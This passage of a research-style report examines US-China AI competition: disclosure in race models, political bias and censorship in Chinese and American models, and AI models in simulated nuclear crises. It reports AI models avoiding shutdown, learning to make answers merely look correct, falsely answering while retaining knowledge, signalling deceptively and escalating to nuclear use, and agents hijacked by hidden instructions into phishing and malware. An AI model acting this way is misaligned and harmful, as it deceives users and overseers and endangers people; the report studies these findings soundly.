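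Both papers find that rivals who know they are close take more risk, that enmity makes this worse, and that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability. They differ on how often openness is harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is harmful only in highly decisive races, and even there the harm may be small. If the rival with the higher score is certain to win, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of 49.5% in their main example, whether knowledge is public or private.

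Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. They conclude that states should know each other's capabilities early in a race, but that keeping capabilities private is safer near the end. It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. Developers improve their models by familiar methods, which suggests that the race is highly decisive, but nobody knows which methods would lead to superintelligence.

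The same paper illustrates the model with past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production. The US Air Force came to expect hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind cannot explain the whole build-up.

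Sputnik had the opposite effect from the one expected of missile disclosure. In October 1957 it showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid a nuclear programme that produced its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These examples make both effects plausible, but the cases differ in more than secrecy, since South Africa also had no neighbour with the means to compete.

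### Seeing a rival slow down

An agreement on restraint would require states to watch a rival slow down and respond in kind, but in both of these models they choose their safety level only once.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI developers that can change speed at any time. The developers are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced system gets ahead of it. Each developer can race or keep pace with safety research. It can also improve its systems in secret for a while, because its rival sees them only once they are deployed.

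If the danger is low, both developers race. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long new systems stay hidden. In between, they can do so only if each would discover soon enough that the other had broken it. For one set of growth and discount rates used in the paper, restraint is impossible when the hazard rate (the rate at which disaster strikes once systems are ahead of safety) is below 0.5, and possible despite any amount of secrecy when the rate is 1 or more. The longest delay in discovery that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

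Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a developer that stops can never restart, and its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster, because stopping alone achieves too little. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. If each is only moderately confident that the other is rational, somewhat faster detection can therefore make impossible an early stop that was possible with slower detection. Very fast detection makes it possible again.

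Recklessness may also spread when rivals can see each other's behaviour. Players in an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han imitated unsafe moves, which suggests this effect, but every group saw its opponents' moves, so there was no comparison with players who could not.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders repair them. The announcement was a warning, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, although it is not clear from public records whether the announcement affected its plans.

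*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders prevent an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its rival. It contains no performance figures or technical instructions, but advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so the rival takes the warning as a sign that it may be falling behind.

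In Ding's example, the rival gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way it loses 3 by speeding up, or 6 if it knows that the danger is real. Once it knows, it benefits on balance from speeding up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with evidence of danger published it, the rival would speed up every time, because 70% of those laboratories are advanced.

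But publication is voluntary, and advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up. If each laboratory gets a reward of 3.25 for publishing, 18% of the advanced ones with such evidence publish, compared with 28% of the others. That lowers the chance that a given warning comes from an advanced laboratory to 60%. The rival is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

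Each warning cuts the risk of an accident by three percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds four. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on balance if the rival speeds up after fewer than three quarters of them. The size of the reward decides whether that happens:

| Reward for publishing | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in overall accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 percentage points |
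| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 percentage points |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 percentage points |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 percentage points |

The changes are small compared with the 3.6% risk of an accident without warnings, partly because most laboratories find nothing to report or keep quiet. If laboratories get no reward for publishing, voluntary warnings can only lower the risk in this model. A laboratory would also suffer from an accident, so it publishes only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. This no longer holds if the warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster rival endangers other people. When the benefit of publishing is small, all laboratories may stay silent because they expect the rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead.

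Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, learning of it would discourage the rival. Similarly, a wide lead makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The results change considerably if laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders. In this version, private reports earn the same reward of 3.25 but reach fewer defenders and cut the risk by only two points. The rival then speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. An advanced laboratory now gains little from going public, so it does this only if the rival is unlikely to react. Of the laboratories of each kind that have evidence of danger, almost a third now report it, and the overall reduction in risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Ding chose these numbers for illustration and assumed that the private channel never leaks.

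### Disclosure in an agreement

Sharing safety methods has the clearest support in these models. If a shared method halved how much safety slows each team down, it would have the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model as doubling μ. For the two teams in the first table, the average risk would fall from 42% to 23% with public knowledge of capabilities, and from 56% to 19% with private knowledge. In practice, the two sides would have to choose carefully which methods to share, because some also increase capability. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it more useful as well as safer.

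Incident reports are least likely to provoke a rival when they reveal little about progress. In Ding's model, a warning does not lead the rival to speed up if weak and strong laboratories are equally likely to make the finding. So states could probably publish ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice. Test results that reveal rare and dangerous skills are better shared through a confidential channel.

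The difference between public and private disclosure matters even more if reporting is compulsory. With Ding's numbers, a rule that made every laboratory publish its dangerous findings would raise the overall accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, because the rival would always speed up. A rule that required private reports would lower the risk by 0.4 points, even though fewer defenders would receive them.

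Reporting a flaw privately is harder between states, because the defenders who need the warning may work for the rival government. A trusted intermediary could pass on the fix without naming the country that found the flaw. But with only two countries at the frontier, the recipient could often guess which one it was.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that restraint depends on learning quickly whether a rival has broken the agreement, while *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that learning how close the rival is in capability can be dangerous. Inspectors acting as intermediaries could confirm that each state had stayed below an agreed capability limit without publishing how far below, if they had a reliable way to check. They would have to report violations promptly, since a long delay would let a cheating state build a lead.

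States could also make openness less dangerous by pledging to share the winner's gains. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the winner gives half of its prize to causes that both sides value as highly as their own success, enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 then chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that competitors are often more willing to join the pledge when they know each other's capabilities, though the winner might become powerful enough to break it.

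Delaying disclosure works better for technical knowledge than for news of violations. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. The laggard keeps enough knowledge to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. A promise of regular payments would be less credible, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

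Sharing discoveries could also make a laggard more dangerous by helping it catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable uses such technology only if it catches up with the leader. When the rewards for being first are high, Stafford and Trager's bargain also requires a gap between the two that is neither too small nor too large. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States differ so widely that the two governments may not agree on whether their gap falls in that range.

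## Whether AI systems built in different countries have different goals

A state could know exactly how capable a rival's AI is without knowing what goals it would pursue. People who fear separate national paths often assume that AI systems will have different goals because different countries built them. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption by asking American and Chinese models about politics and morality. The models' answers differ on Taiwan and other subjects on which Beijing controls discussion, but are similar on general moral questions. There is far less evidence about what goals the models pursue when they act.

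### How national aims enter a model

A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. Where a government controls the press, its views become part of that collection. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for Chinese state media. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese, matched material the state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

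Waight and colleagues gave an American model, Meta's Llama 2, extra training on text from Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. But exposure to this material does not clearly separate Chinese models from American ones, because American developers also train on Chinese web pages, and their models can complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete such phrases more often than those in the original study.

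After pre-training, developers train the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, a stage called post-training. The raters and their instructions can introduce a national point of view. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They kept only scenarios in which the two answers tended to be consistent.

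Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about equally likely to side with China or its opponent. Afterwards, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. They were roughly 77 to 1 when the opponent was the United States, but only about 2 to 1 when it was Indonesia. All three Western models moved away from China during post-training. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, while the fourth, Yi, moved slightly away.

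With only seven models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that models may have had leanings before post-training that multiple-choice questions did not reveal. Their results therefore do not show that pre-training is harmless, and Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests it is not.

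Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have and train it to follow them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes principles for an experiment on what happens when training rewards misbehaviour. They state that ChatGPT "values America" and that American products should succeed. They also give a patriotic reason for honesty, which is that a rival country could beat America merely by catching American AI cheating on its tests. A government that wanted a patriotic model could ask a developer for something similar, though writing a value down does not guarantee that the model will acquire it.

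China has the clearest legal requirements. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes these rules in detail. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before release, and 238 services did so in 2024. The regulator also audits models. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

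These requirements also cover training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. According to a summary by the company Tech Jack Solutions, a dataset fails if more than 5% of its content is illegal or violates core socialist values. A separate draft standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of those values first among the risks in training data.

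A company can also comply without changing the model. For *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) put 50 political questions to DeepSeek's website. The website sometimes began an answer, stopped, and replaced the text with a suggestion to change the subject. They concluded that it was blocking answers the model could give. A downloaded copy of the model would not have that filter, but would keep any censorship learned in training.

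A government can also set a model's aims when deploying it. A defence ministry could tell a system which side it is on, connect it to intelligence data and train it further on military records. Governments can also pressure suppliers by threatening to end their contracts, as the United States did in its June 2026 memorandum. The model's origin may matter little in such cases, since two hostile armies could download the same open-weight model and give it opposite orders.

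### Goals that no state chose

Developers reward behaviour they can observe, and a model may learn something other than what they intended. For example, if raters prefer answers that look correct, training can favour a model that is good at making its answers look correct, even if neither the company nor its government wanted that result.

Training on a narrow subject can also have wider effects. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds, for each language, the direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from other roles it can play. The similarity between two languages' directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.785 among 29 languages other than Chinese, but only 0.509 between Chinese and those languages. The paper links this gap to Qwen3, a Chinese model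 that refuses or falsely answers sensitive political questions in Chinese although it retains the knowledge. Censorship training might have changed the model's character more broadly in Chinese, but the difference could also come from the unusually large amount of Chinese text Qwen3 was probably trained on.

Models everywhere might share some unintended goals. The cases of shutdown avoidance that the United Nations panel cited had no obvious connection to any country's aims. If ordinary training methods can produce this behaviour, American and Chinese systems could both acquire it. They would then have similar goals that neither government wanted.

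### Answers to political questions

A model that agrees with almost anything can seem to have strong political views. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, therefore asked every question in two opposite forms. For example, one statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reversed statement was that it would do more to undermine stability.

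They scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American) and averaged the two forms:

net position = (score on the original + score on the reverse) / 2.

A model that agreed with both statements would score +1 and −1, for a net position of 0. A model that agreed with the first and disagreed with the second would score +1 both times, for a net position of +1. The correction mattered for the French model Mistral Small, which agreed with statements more than any other model but had a net position of only +0.05.

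Five of the 11 models were Chinese, five were American and one was European. Guey and colleagues asked each about seven topics, in English and Mandarin and in both forms, 64 times over, which produced 19,712 responses. The Chinese models averaged −0.75 and all leaned towards China. The American models averaged +0.12, ranging from −0.28 to +0.52, so they were closer to neutral and more divided among themselves. The size of the difference depended on the subject:

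| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Dollar dominance | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

The gap is widest on China's territorial claims and its conduct in Xinjiang. On the role of the dollar, both groups leaned towards China by almost the same amount.

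The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's country of origin. Each explained about 9% of the variation in the responses, as did the topic. Much of the rest came from differences between models from the same country and from random variation. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so switching from English to another language does not by itself explain the effect. An American model asked in Mandarin can therefore give answers close to those of a Chinese model asked in English. Guey and colleagues tested only one model from most companies, so they could not separate the influence of a country from that of a particular developer.

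A less direct test gave broadly similar results. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, without mentioning opinions, to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favourable its own description was. Both the language and the developer's region affected the results. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese generally described Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably.

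Models from the same country also differed markedly. In the earlier version of the study, Buyl and colleagues found that Google's model favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to Chinese and Russian positions, and Alibaba's was more international.

Censorship is easier to recognise than a political leaning, because a model can refuse to answer or say something plainly false. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, and the other models 0% to 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo,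 the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's university origins might also explain it, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the censorship.

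US government tests also show that language strongly affects how a model answers. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The model showed little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

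CAISI has a stake in these comparisons. The president's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the September report as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". CAISI's score also counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it could not detect a pro-American bias. But Guey and his co-authors, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also found a pro-China leaning in Chinese models, and it was stronger in Mandarin. CAISI's stake alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

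*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was more biased about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese. The paper suggests that the developer might have trained the model to promote Chinese positions to foreigners, but describes this as speculation.

### Answers to moral questions

Chinese models look much less Chinese in surveys of general values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to two questionnaires with those of thousands of people in the two countries. One questionnaire asked about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other asked how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment.

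On both questionnaires, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. On the questions about justifiable actions, the models were on average 0.30 closer to Americans, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. In the main comparison on the other questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that Chinese models were closer to Chinese people than American models were. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it came from China, only slightly reduced the tilt toward American answers.

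Much of the models' tilt toward American answers came from a few topics. Like Americans, the models put great weight on avoiding harm to others. They were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. However, the questionnaire on moral concerns separates the two populations poorly. The Chinese participants' average answers to it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people, though the models' tilt was much stronger.

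Other studies give a less consistent picture of Chinese models. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen's answers in Chinese closely matched values that earlier research had associated with China, while DeepSeek's answers about hierarchy resembled those of American models. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was more likely than an American model to regard a big smile as ideal, the reverse of the expected cultural difference. The results varied with the model and the values tested, and do not support the idea of a single Chinese moral outlook in AI.

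### Why the political and moral results differ

The Chinese government has strong reasons to control a model's answers about Taiwan or the Communist Party, and its regulator checks those answers. The government has less reason to care how a model answers questions about whether divorce is justifiable. Political training can therefore change a model's answers on a limited set of subjects and leave its other answers mostly the same.

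*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports both patterns. All the models' answers in Mandarin moved towards a Western moral baseline. But DeepSeek differed most from Western models when answering in Mandarin about institutional subjects, such as corruption or governance. The paper attributes this to content moderation, although this part of the study was exploratory and each rating came from a single response.

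Shared training material could explain why the models are otherwise so similar. About half of the text on the web is in English, and developers everywhere need as much text as they can get. Haslett and colleagues also suspect that standard training in harmlessness favours the American answers, since the models and the American participants both rated avoiding harm as their highest concern. Both explanations are guesses, because the companies do not publish their training data. If they are right, Chinese models acquired some American values through shared training text and methods, even though Chinese law requires socialist values.

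Developers may also transfer values through distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on a larger model's answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers could pick up the moral judgments in them along with the skills.

A model trained on another model's outputs does not necessarily copy all of its behaviour. In July 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on an experiment by CTGT, an American company that builds customised models. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that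 evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

This is compatible with the idea that American values spread through copying. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so the copied answers may have contained little political censorship. Copying answers about politics might produce a different result. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The experiment still shows that a model can learn from a Chinese one without acquiring its political restrictions, which weakens the case for judging a system by the origin of the models it learned from. Albergotti points out that the same process might also remove useful safeguards.

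Buyl and colleagues argue that no neutral position exists from which to measure bias, and that competing outlooks among models can be healthy for democracy. They would rather regulators stop a few companies from dominating the market than force every model to be neutral. On this view, the American tilt that models share in their moral answers could be a greater problem than their disagreement over Taiwan. But the argument is about what people read, and it applies less easily to systems that act on their own.

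### Opinions expressed and goals pursued

A model expresses an opinion when it answers that Taiwan belongs to China. It pursues a goal if it takes steps towards an outcome, changes its methods when they fail, and keeps working towards the same outcome in different situations. A model could give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and still write equally good software for a Taiwanese company, while another could answer every political question neutrally and secretly do worse work for one country's customers.

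The surveys and political questionnaires measure opinions. These opinions change greatly with the language of the prompt, which is a reason not to treat them as goals, because a system with a firm aim should keep it when the user switches from Mandarin to English. Refusals and false answers are somewhat closer to conduct because they deprive the user of information. But they show that a model has learned to avoid certain subjects, not that it works to advance China's interests.

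*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested strategies rather than opinions. Models from four Chinese companies wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single American model turned all the strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type. Successful types spread until only one remained.

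If all three types did equally well, aggression would take over in a third of the simulations. With the standard instructions, it took over in 1% for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese average was 5.0%, the same as in earlier research on Western models, so the Chinese companies' models differed more from each other than the Chinese and Western averages did. The earlier research used a different method to turn strategies into code, which makes the match less certain.

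Instructions also had a large effect. When GLM-5.1 revised its own strategies, aggressive strategies took over in 23% of the simulations. More importantly, Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which type of strategy to write, so the result depends on how well their aggressive strategies performed against the others and does not show how aggressive the models would choose to be. Pham and colleagues' race experiment let models choose, and models from three American companies differed widely. In both studies, the developer appears to matter at least as much as the country, though the models had nothing to gain for a nation in either game.

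CAISI's tests of AI agents in 2025 involved more realistic actions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Chinese and American systems behaved differently in these tests, but the difference is evidence of weak safeguards rather than different goals, because the hijacked agents were following instructions that could have come from anyone.

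A better test of national goals would be to give models from both countries the same practical task, such as repairing software or planning an investment, and change only which country benefits. If a Chinese model did better work for Chinese users in every language, or an American model did so for Americans, that would be evidence of a national goal. Researchers could run this test on commercial models, but not on the systems that armies and intelligence agencies have trained on secret data, which are the most likely to have national goals.

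## What could happen when AI systems with different goals interact

AI systems with different goals are not necessarily dangerous to one another, since they may be able to trade, and even systems with the same goal can get in each other's way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination as the failure of systems with the same goal to achieve it together. It defines conflict as systems with different goals reaching an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making any other worse off. This definition includes trade wars and exhausted fisheries as well as military attacks.

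### Miscoordination and conflict

AI systems with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, often because they follow incompatible conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an emergency vehicle approached, both copies had the goal of letting it through, but the American-trained copy pulled over to the right and the Indian-trained copy to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

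Two states' AI systems could misinterpret each other even if they share a goal. Suppose the American and Chinese early-warning systems both have the goal of preventing accidental war. The American system switches off a radar to show that it is standing down, and the Chinese system interprets the shutdown as preparation for an attack. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on what the signal means, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

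Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. If two systems share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow. A small experiment in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) supports this. Models from xAI and OpenAI formed mixed teams in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. The mixed teams' scores fell between those each model reached with copies of itself, whereas older game-playing systems did much worse with unfamiliar partners. But communication takes time. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

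Better communication does not remove a conflict of interest. If two states each tell their AI system to secure the same strait for their own navy, the systems may understand each other perfectly, but one side's gain is still the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who want the same prize do not share a goal in the relevant sense. If an American and a Chinese system had each learned to put its own country first, that similarity would make them rivals.

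### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Fighting destroys part of what two rivals want, so both could usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon emphasised two reasons why states sometimes fight anyway: each side has private information that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate, and nobody can enforce the promises they make. Hammond and colleagues cite his article and list both problems among the major causes of costly conflict.

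Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A side that thinks it has a 50% chance of winning expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. If both sides think this, any split that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both than a fight. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, it expects 55 from fighting and will not accept less.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Value of fighting to each side | Acceptable splits |
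|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | Any that gives each side at least 40 |
| 60% | 50 | Only 50–50 |
| 65% | 55 | None, because the demands add up to 110 |

In general, an acceptable split exists only if

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 + (c₁ + c₂) / V,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates of their own chances, c₁ and c₂ are their costs of fighting and V is the value of the prize. In this example, bargaining fails once the estimates add up to more than 120%.

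The two sides want the same things in every row of the table. Only their beliefs differ, and two estimates of 65% cannot both be right. The sides could correct the mistake by comparing evidence, but one side's confidence might rest on secret access to the other's computer networks. The other side would close that access if it were revealed, and might suspect a bluff if told only of a hidden advantage.

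Two sides that agree on their odds of winning can still end up fighting if nobody can enforce their promises. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Their chances are even today, but next year one side will have a much better AI system and an 80% chance of winning. It could then expect 70 from fighting, so it would leave its rival at most 30 in any deal. The rival expects 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a lasting 50–50 split, but nothing would stop the stronger side from reopening the deal once it had the better system.

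Goals still matter because they affect how much each side wants to avoid a fight. If the whole prize is worth 100, an AI system that ignored human casualties might count the losses from fighting as 2 instead of 10. If both sides' systems did this, and each side put its own chance of winning at 53%, no deal would satisfy both. But different goals can also make agreement easier. Suppose the prize is a port and a fishing ground. One side values the port at 80 and the fishing ground at 20, and the other has the opposite preferences. Each can take the part it prefers and get 80. If fighting would mean losses of 10, that is better than fighting for everything unless a side thinks its chance of winning is above 90%.

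Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might let states bind themselves in ways they cannot today, for example by giving a system instructions that no later government could change. They add that this would help a state make threats as well as keep agreements. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership, is an early example of an automated threat of this kind. A binding threat may deter an enemy, but it is dangerous if a false alarm triggers it.

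### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known crisis experiment, from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to the side that had made the move.

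King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. These signals include alerts and posturing as well as threats, so the 95% figure does not measure weapons use. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once, and simulated accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's nuclear moves to all-out war.

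In simulated war scenarios, the models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

The outcome of some games depended on the kind of private information that Fearon described. In one of them, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when the stakes were higher it usually did more than it had signaled.

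Time pressure seemed to matter too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

All three models come from American companies, so these games do not test whether models from different countries are more likely to fight. The models were opponents because Payne assigned them to rival states. Even when a model played against a copy of itself, at least one side sent nuclear signals, so two states could not avoid this danger just by using the same model.

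Another simulation had a calmer result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states run by AI players. In the first version, the states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of Payne's results and an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). All five models in that study escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The contrast suggests that a simulation's design strongly influences whether models escalate.

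In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) questioned eight American and Chinese models separately, asking each what a state should do in 76 nuclear crises and repeating every question five times. Baidu's ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% of its answers, the lowest rate, and Z.ai's GLM did so in 23%, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to country of origin. Which state the models were advising had a larger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts, so the result of a single game between two models could easily be misleading.

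*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) had models from different countries play the United States in a simulated Taiwan crisis. For the first diplomatic move, Alibaba's Qwen proposed a summit, as the human player had done, while ChatGPT and Gemini arranged a phone call with Chinese officials. In this case at least, a Chinese model did not act against the United States when representing it.

### When models from different countries meet

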